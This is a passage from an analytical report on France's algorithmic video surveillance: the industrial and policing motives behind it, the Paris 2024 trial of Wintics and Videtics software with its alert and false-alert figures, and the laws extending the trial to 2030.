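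The committee also presented French products as an ethical alternative to the intrusive technologies of China, Russia and the United States. This is the least convincing part of its case, because AN2V was asking for facial recognition at the same time, and a product's country of origin does not determine how police use it.

Mercier makes a more cautious case for the ministry. She writes that the security forces need up-to-date technology at the best price and "when necessary sovereign". French companies and products accounted for 95% of the ministry's trials, and small firms and start-ups for 75%. But she says the trials began with needs that police, gendarmes, firefighters, intelligence services and transport operators expressed in workshops. She also says the organisers and security forces preferred mature products that their staff already knew how to use, so the Games were not mainly an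 occasion for innovation.

These workshops count against the claim that nobody had identified a need, but the campaign can fairly say that the ministry had no independent evidence that VSA would meet it. Technopolice cites a 2020 report in which the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found no overall correlation between cameras and street crime. It also cites a study for the gendarmerie in which footage from public cameras had helped in only 1.13% of solved cases. Both concern ordinary cameras, so they cast doubt on the usefulness of the camera network that VSA depends on but do not measure what the software adds.

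### Police demand, staffing and a football final

Police interest in VSA predates the sector contract. Officers had been buying BriefCam since 2015, without a national plan. Police unions also wanted more technology, though VSA was not their first concern. Alliance Police Nationale's contribution to Mis put drones first and gave only one sentence to cameras with artificial intelligence, which the union considered effective for surveillance and tracing.

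Staffing is another plausible motive. The Comité d'évaluation reports that planners expected to need 22,000 private guards a day at the Games and looked to technology to reduce the number of police and gendarmes needed. The rail company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so it has a reason to want automatic alerts, whoever makes the software. The industry also promoted its products as a way to manage with fewer staff.

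The disorder at the Champions League final in Paris on 28 May 2022 only partly explains the government's support for algorithmic video surveillance, because the Conseil d'État had examined a draft provision seven months before the match. Within two weeks of the final, the government's delegate for major sporting events recommended a legal framework for algorithms that could count people and detect abnormal situations or crowd movements. Two Senate committees later made a similar recommendation, and the government gained a strong public argument.

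BriefCam is the hardest case for the campaign's theory, because a policy designed to favour French companies does not explain why an Israeli product became so common in French towns and police services. The campaign could reply that foreign success prompted the policy. The industry's own documents lend this some support, since the strategic committee told Mis that video analysis was among the fields where French products were clearly weak. But then industrial policy was responding to an existing market and cannot have created the demand that BriefCam was meeting.

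Major sporting events are therefore better described as "catalysts", Picaud's term, than as driving the spread of VSA as a whole, although "driving" comes closer to describing their role in the state's trials and the 2023 law. She argues that these events give companies a showcase, lawmakers an opportunity to change the rules and developers a place to test software outside the laboratory. They also bring technology firms that know little about policing into contact with future customers.

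She argues that opposition was weak because politicians find it risky to oppose security measures when they fear a terrorist attack, people resist surveillance less at a festive event, and a time limit makes surveillance easier to accept. This explanation does not depend on lobbying, but she does find that many public officials were receptive to the industry's requests. She also questions whether the subsidies were well spent when the technology's effectiveness remained uncertain.

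## What the Paris 2024 trial showed about the chosen companies

In the Olympic trial, the Paris police prefecture, the transport operators RATP and SNCF, and the town of Cannes tested VSA in stations and streets at 33 events from April to December 2024. All except Cannes used software from Wintics, so the trial produced far more evidence about that company than about its competitors.

### What the law allowed

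The 2023 law allowed only real-time analysis, and only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It banned facial recognition, other biometric techniques and links to other files of personal data. A prefect had to authorise each use, for a month at most.

A decree allowed the software to detect eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, a person on the ground after a fall, movement in the wrong direction, and a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area. The software could flag an abandoned suitcase but not look for its owner, which is partly why SNCF and RATP cancelled the tests they had planned for 2024 under Prevent PCP.

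Alerts displayed the type of event the software had detected, but not what in the picture had triggered them. RATP would have liked alerts to show the trigger, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture for themselves.

### How the state chose the companies

Because time was short, the state signed one national contract instead of letting each user choose a supplier. It launched the tender in August 2023 and notified the winners in December. It left out drone footage, which the law permitted, because the technology was not mature enough. It also ruled out software that keeps learning while in use. The Comité d'évaluation thinks these limits may have deterred companies with more sophisticated products.

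The contract had three regional lots and one for public transport. The regional lots covered Île-de-France, around Paris; the south-east, Corsica and the overseas territories; and the rest of France. Bidders had to offer detection of intrusions, crowd movements and abnormal density. Detection of abandoned objects, weapons, people on the ground and fires was optional.

The national testing laboratory, LNE, ran two rounds of tests on five competing products, using images the Interior Ministry had made for the purpose. The national cybersecurity agency then examined the products. Technical value counted for 60% of the final score and price for 40%. The Comité also gives weights for the technical criteria. These add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of the technical score. If so, detection performance in the tests made up only about 22% of the total score, and price counted for nearly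 twice as much.

Each lot had several ranked winners. The second-ranked company would get work only if the first declined it, which never happened. To test a range of products, the state allowed a company to come first in only one regional lot. Wintics came first in Île-de-France and also in the transport lot, which the rule did not cover. Videtics came first in the south-east and ChapsVision in the remaining regions.

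This attempt at variety failed because every user except Cannes was in Île-de-France. As a result, Wintics supplied the prefecture, RATP and SNCF, Videtics supplied Cannes, and nobody tested ChapsVision's software. The campaign also lists Orange Business and Ipsotek as contractors, but these two supplied none of the tests. They can have been at most a reserve, since the other three companies held all the first places.

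### Scale and cost

The Comité says the trial covered about 70 sites and 800 cameras at its largest. The camera figure adds up the most cameras that each user ran in a single test, so it understates how many the software analysed in all. During the Olympics, RATP rotated through 830 cameras in batches of up to 300, and SNCF used another 316.

By 6 January 2025 the Interior Ministry had committed about 886,000 euros under the contract: 385,000 for RATP, 238,000 for SNCF, 222,000 for the police prefecture and 41,000 for Cannes. Wintics supplied the first three, which accounted for about 95% of the money. RATP, SNCF and Cannes had to repay the ministry in full. The price depended on the number of cameras under licence, which is one reason SNCF limited itself to 300 at a time.

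### Which detections worked

The table gives the main counts for Wintics's software. Each user decided for itself what counted as a false alert, so comparisons between users are only rough.

| User and period | Detection | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) |
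| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned objects | 629 | 423 (67%) |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 |

The prefecture compiled no statistics during the Olympics because, it said, its officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. That is hard to reconcile with its totals for the six events, which appear to include the Olympics and, if so, imply a figure below 78%.

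Intrusion detection did well. It detected people crossing railway tracks and others entering a closed area to urinate. Many of its errors came from perspective, because the head and chest of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track in a flat image. Moving branches, animals and insects also set off alerts at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site.

The good results for density are partly due to the settings. Users often chose a high threshold, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre, to spare operators false alarms. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. The Comité lists crowd movements among the detections that worked satisfactorily, but then calls the results uncertain. "Uncertain" is more accurate, because SNCF recorded only two such movements and the prefecture another two.

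Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. The software could not tell people apart, so it could treat a suitcase as attended when a stranger stood next to it. It also mistook benches, bins, puddles and shadows for luggage. Of SNCF's 270 Olympic alerts for abandoned objects, 168 were false and another 81 were for cleaning equipment, leaving 21 that SNCF considered relevant. More seriously, the software sometimes classed people, particularly homeless people, as objects when they were sitting or standing still.

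Both companies' products were very bad at detecting falls and fires. During the set-up phase, the prefecture gave up on detecting falls because Wintics's software confused a person with any object of similar size. In Cannes, Videtics's software took the pavement for someone lying on the ground. Both products mistook car headlights, flashing police lights and illuminated signs for fires. Wintics accepted that its fall detection was limited, but replied that everyone had known this when the state awarded the contract. The ministry still thought fall detection was worth testing. Wintics had also chosen not to develop weapon detection because it did not consider its software good enough.

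### Cannes and Videtics

Videtics had a poor start at the film festival in May 2024, when its software raised 37,194 alarms from 17 cameras in 13 days. The single municipal police officer on each shift received about two a minute, day and night. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. Weapon detection reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns police officers were carrying.

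Results improved at later events, especially the Christmas market. The town chose lower cameras and raised the alert thresholds, while Videtics refined the settings and set up an on-call service. The software now detected soldiers' weapons, though it still misidentified bag straps and pushchairs as guns. The marathon went less well because the software had the direction of travel reversed and Videtics did not correct it before the race ended.

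These results do not show whether Videtics or Wintics has the better product. Cannes had far fewer cameras, and its early problems came partly from having only four days to adjust the system before the festival. The Comité attributes much of the improvement to better preparation and coordination, and a second season with Wintics might have brought similar gains in Paris.

### The events nobody counted

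Operators look at every alert, so false ones are easy to count. Counting the events the software missed requires someone to watch all the same footage, and the users rarely had enough staff for that. The error rates above therefore show how often an alert was right, but not what share of real intrusions or abandoned bags the software found.

SNCF reviewed its incident reports and found no missed event that its chosen cameras and settings should have caught. This is mildly reassuring, but those reports would not include an incident that nobody noticed. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in the closed zone. The prefecture checked whether there had been others only after the Comité asked, and it found none.

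The Comité wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, to see whether the software reacted. It also asked several times for checks on samples of footage, but only some users carried them out, and only occasionally. As a result, the trial could not establish how far an operator can rely on the software when it raises no alert.

### Few interventions

Even correct alerts seldom made a difference. During the Olympics, RATP's operators judged 1,569 alerts correct but passed only 14 to the security control room, partly because so many staff were already in the stations. The prefecture said 55 of its alerts during the Paralympics prompted some action by the command room. But the Comité counts only one police intervention in the whole trial that depended on the software, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne.

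SNCF made seven interventions, three of them before the Games. RATP passed 62 cases to its control room over the whole trial, and a few led to interventions. The only check in Cannes involved a blunt sword that someone had won at a fair.

The Comité calls the operational value "limited but real". The software was most useful in large areas with few staff, as long as someone could get there quickly. RATP halved its response time once an alert came in. The Games were a poor test of this because the authorities had filled the venues with police, soldiers and volunteers.

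### Training on the footage

The campaign feared that companies would use the trial to refine their models on footage of real crowds. The Comité rejects this, stating that the companies had trained their software beforehand and that the software did not keep learning from the cameras. It reasons that the companies did not collect footage for further training because the law did not allow it.

A legal ban is weak evidence of compliance, but the technical arrangements in Cannes support the Comité. The town put Videtics's software on a separate server with no outside connection, and the company's staff had to come in person to maintain it. RATP also isolated its system from its ordinary video network.

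The evidence is against the claim that the companies took the footage, but they did learn where their products failed in real conditions. Users reported detection problems, and the companies used these reports to improve their models' training, although they could install only some of the updates in time for the Olympics.

### A showcase for whom?

The description of the trial as a showcase fits Wintics best, since its software ran at Olympic venues and in dozens of stations. But the publicity included an official account of the software mistaking homeless people for luggage. Videtics could demonstrate its software in just one town, and ChapsVision gained only a place on the contract.

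Companies outside the trial may not have suffered much. The Comité received information that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems, and that companies the state had not selected were still offering them. It cites the Saint-Nazaire bridge, where the département of Loire-Atlantique installed a system in June 2023. When the prefecture opposed the system, the département went to court.

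### Civil liberties and the extension laws

The Comité concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in either its design or its operation, though it found that the public had not been properly informed. This conclusion is reasonable because the software could not identify anyone and left every decision to a person. It would not necessarily hold for a longer or wider scheme, and the software's mistaking homeless people for objects shows that errors can affect some groups more than others. The Comité left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

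A Sénat review found the results too limited to justify either making VSA permanent or abandoning it, and gave several reasons to extend the trial. Parliament had already tried to do so through a transport security law. On 24 April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews laws before they take effect, ruled that the extension had not even an indirect link to the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the ruling in a submission on another law. The objection was procedural, so Parliament could try again with a more suitable bill.

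The government used article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to extend the trial to 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. A supporter of the extension acknowledged the mismatch in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, but argued that the first trial had been too short and that an experiment should not drag on. In *Amendement n° 78* (2025), K/Bidi, Faucillon and colleagues proposed deleting the article, but deputies rejected this. Green deputies proposed restricting the trial to the six months around the Games, which would have matched its stated reason much better.

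The Sénat adopted the final text on 5 February 2026, with the 2027 date unchanged. Article 35, renumbered as article 47, addressed two weaknesses of the first trial. Cannes had complained that only municipal police officers could see the alerts, and the new text let other local agents see them under an officer's constant supervision. It also required training on civil liberties and ethics, which the Paris prefecture had not specifically given its operators.

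Within months, the government included a further extension of the trial in its RIPOST bill on public order. *Amendement n°CL318* (2026), by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues from the Socialist group, proposed deleting the article containing the extension, and the committee agreed. The government then tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore the article and run the trial until 31 December 2030. Green deputies there objected that no evaluation had convincingly shown that VSA worked.

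According to La Quadrature du Net, article 50 of the final law extends the trial to 2030 and allows VSA around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious attacks on people, even when no event is taking place. Authorisations can last three months and be renewed. The Conseil constitutionnel approved almost all of the law in the summer of 2026.

These laws are much stronger evidence than Ipsotek's facial recognition for the campaign's claim that the trial opened the way to wider uses, because that product played no part in the tests. La Quadrature du Net describes a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension makes the next seem normal. Parliament has now lengthened the trial twice and broadened it once, before any second evaluation. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) describes the RIPOST article as prolonging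 the trial and widening its scope.

The government's amendment required an authorisation to be suspended once the conditions for it were no longer met. But a building at permanent risk might always meet those conditions, so La Quadrature du Net has good reason to warn of nearly permanent surveillance.

In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether Wintics and Videtics would supply the extended trial or new companies would replace them. It also asked whether the evaluation committee would continue. The February law had provided for a committee with an independent chair to report by 30 September 2027, but the government's amendment in the Assemblée nationale moved that deadline to 2030.
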